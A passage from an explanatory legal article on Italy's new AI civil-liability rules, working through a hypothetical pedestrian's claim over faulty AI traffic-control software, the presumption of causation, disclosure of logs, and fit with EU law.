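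The company can also try to show that fulfilling its duty would have made no difference. Suppose the fault appears on average in one of every fifty simulated sensor failures, and the experts agree on how many simulations a proper test would have included. With ten simulations, the test would have had about an 18 per cent chance of finding the fault. The accident would then probably have happened anyway, so the company has rebutted the presumption. With a hundred simulations, the chance rises to about 87 per cent, and the rebuttal fails. The chance passes 50 per cent at around thirty-five simulations. The company will therefore argue that a proper test needed only a few simulations, while the pedestrian will argue that it needed many.

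A defendant that cannot explain what its own system did is in a weak position, because the presumption stands if neither side can find out why the software gave two green lights. That seems fair if the defendant chose to sell a system it could not fully explain and broke a safety duty in doing so. It is less fair to a small business that bought the system and committed a minor breach, since it may understand the software no better than the injured person does.

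### Why is a certificate not a defence?

Under Article 19, even certified compliance with the AI Act does not by itself exclude liability. De Mari Casareto dal Verme explains this by distinguishing safety rules, which determine whether a company may sell a system, from liability rules, which determine who pays when it causes harm. He thinks the government wanted to prevent the AI Act from becoming a safe harbour against every claim.

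There are also practical reasons not to let conformity exclude liability. A conformity assessment covers a type of system before it is sold, not how a city installed it at one junction two years later. For most of the uses in Annex III, including traffic control, the AI Act also lets the provider carry out the assessment without an outside body. If conformity excluded liability, the traffic company could in effect grant itself immunity.

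Compliance is still very useful to a defendant. If the company fulfilled all its AI Act duties, there is no breach, so the pedestrian cannot use the presumption. If she sues for fault, the company's records would also be good evidence of care. The words "by itself" allow this. She would have to show that a careful company would have done more than the Act required, perhaps because the city had reported two earlier cases of conflicting lights.

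Compliance helps the city much less. Its liability depends on its control over the lights, so a certificate for the software would not exempt it from paying compensation.

### The pedestrian's claim, with and without the logs

She cannot use the presumption for an accident in March 2027, because the high-risk duties have been postponed. Moving the accident to March 2028 would not be enough by itself, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities also have until 2030 to comply. Suppose the company supplies a completely redesigned version in January 2028 and the accident happens two months later. She sues the company for fault and claims €400,000.

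#### If the company produces the logs

She shows the judge the bus video and the city's contract. The judge orders the company to produce one hour of logs, the risk file on sensors and the relevant test results.

The logs show that a sensor stopped responding at 17:41. The software treated the missing data as an empty road and gave the crossing a green light while the cars still had one. The risk file lists sensor failure as a danger, with a note to test it "in the next release", but there are no test results. A court-appointed expert concludes that the company broke its duty to manage a known risk. The breach also helps to prove fault, because breaking a safety rule is a form of negligence in Italian law.

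The judge presumes that the breach caused the accident. The company asks the expert to run the missing test, hoping to show that it would not have revealed the problem, but the software fails every time. The company is liable for the full €400,000, minus any share due to the pedestrian's own fault.

The logs could also have defeated her claim against the company. If they had shown a correct red signal and a broken relay, the software would not have caused the accident. She would then have had to rely on her claim against the city, which is responsible for the relay as part of the lights.

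#### If the company withholds them

The company might instead refuse to produce anything, arguing that the logs would reveal how its algorithm works. The judge could then offer to limit access to the expert, the lawyers and one person from each side. If the company still refuses, it is hard to see what good reason it could have.

The judge weighs the other evidence. The video shows both green lights, and nothing suggests a broken relay. The judge therefore treats as admitted that the software sent the conflicting signals after a sensor failed, and that the company had not tested for this. From those facts the judge can find a breach of the AI Act, and under Article 18 that breach is presumed to have caused the accident. The company now has to rebut the presumption without the records that would have helped it most. It may also be too late to produce them now, because Italian civil procedure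 sets strict deadlines for submitting evidence.

She still has to prove that her losses amount to €400,000, since the company's logs don't cover her medical bills. But she has got as far as she would have with the logs, and has probably spent less, because the expert has less to examine. Withholding the logs was a mistake if they would have shown a broken relay. If they were as damaging as in the first version, the company lost nothing in this lawsuit by withholding them and kept them from other people injured by the same fault.

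For the original accident in March 2027, she could still obtain the order, but the company might argue that logs it kept voluntarily were not yet "AI Act documents", so withholding them should lead only to inferences. The draft gives this argument some support because it defines the documents by reference to articles of the Act. However, those articles already describe the documents, even though the duty to keep them has not begun.

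### Objections to the new rules

Companies and their associations objected to similar disclosure rules while the EU was debating its liability proposal, mainly because they feared exposing trade secrets. Protective measures answer much of this objection, but an engineer who reads a competitor's risk files will still remember what they contain. Courts can reduce this risk by relying on independent experts. They will need enough experts who understand AI and don't work for the industry, but Article 22 of the draft requires public bodies to apply the decree without extra funding.

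Companies also object that people will bring speculative claims to force a settlement. If producing the documents costs €20,000, a company may prefer to pay €8,000 to someone with a poor case. The plausibility test and the limit to proportionate orders should stop many such claims, and a claimant who loses can expect to pay costs. These protections depend on judges applying them early. The objection would be justified if judges treated any claim that mentions AI as plausible and routinely ordered all four kinds of document.

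The opposite danger matters as much. People without evidence like the bus video may never reach the disclosure stage, and those who do will receive technical files they cannot read. The pedestrian will probably have to advance some of the expert's fees, which is worthwhile with €400,000 at stake. It would not be worthwhile for someone who lost €2,000 because of a faulty automated decision, unless a consumer association took up the case.

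#### Do the rules fit EU law?

The 2022 proposal predicted that if the EU did not act, member states would adapt their own liability rules to AI, and that the differences would raise costs for companies operating across the EU. Italy has now made roughly this kind of change. A company that sells the same traffic software in Bologna and Lyon may face a presumption of causation in Bologna but not in Lyon.

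This is a drawback, but it does not in itself breach EU law. Cyber Security 360 notes that the AI Act does not directly govern compensation, which leaves member states considerable freedom. A product's regulatory approval does not normally settle who pays for the harm it causes, so a company would have only a weak objection if Article 19 made it pay compensation in Italy despite full compliance with the AI Act.

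The risk of conflict is greatest for claims about defective products, because member states cannot depart from the EU rules on these claims, including the rules on presumptions. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about a hepatitis B vaccine, that national courts could infer causation from serious and consistent evidence but could not treat it as automatically proved whenever certain predetermined facts were present. That judgment concerned the old directive, but a developer could cite it against any attempt to use Article 18 in a product claim.

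The decree leaves the product liability rules unchanged, so product claims and fault claims each have their own rules on obtaining documents and on presumptions. The pedestrian's lawyer should therefore set out the two claims separately and request documents under both sets of rules. Otherwise, an appeal court might find that the trial judge applied the wrong presumption.

Civil courts and regulators could also disagree about what the AI Act requires. The national cybersecurity agency might examine the traffic software and find no breach, while a judge in Bologna finds one. The judge can ask the EU Court of Justice to interpret the Act, which would settle the legal issue for everyone, but the parties could still disagree about whether this company's testing was adequate.

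### Has a court applied these rules?

Accounts published since 30 September 2026, including Mondaq's, mention no ruling on Articles 16 to 19. A ruling this early is unlikely because Italian civil cases usually take well over a year at first instance, and judges deal with disclosure only after the parties have exchanged their written arguments. Disclosure orders are also seldom published.

In early cases, courts may have to decide whether the rules cover harm that happened before the decree. Italian courts generally apply new procedural rules to steps taken after those rules come into force, so someone injured in 2025 who sues in 2027 has a good argument for a disclosure order. The presumption is less likely to apply to that claim, because Italian courts tend to treat rules on the burden of proof as substantive law, which normally applies only to events after it comes into force.
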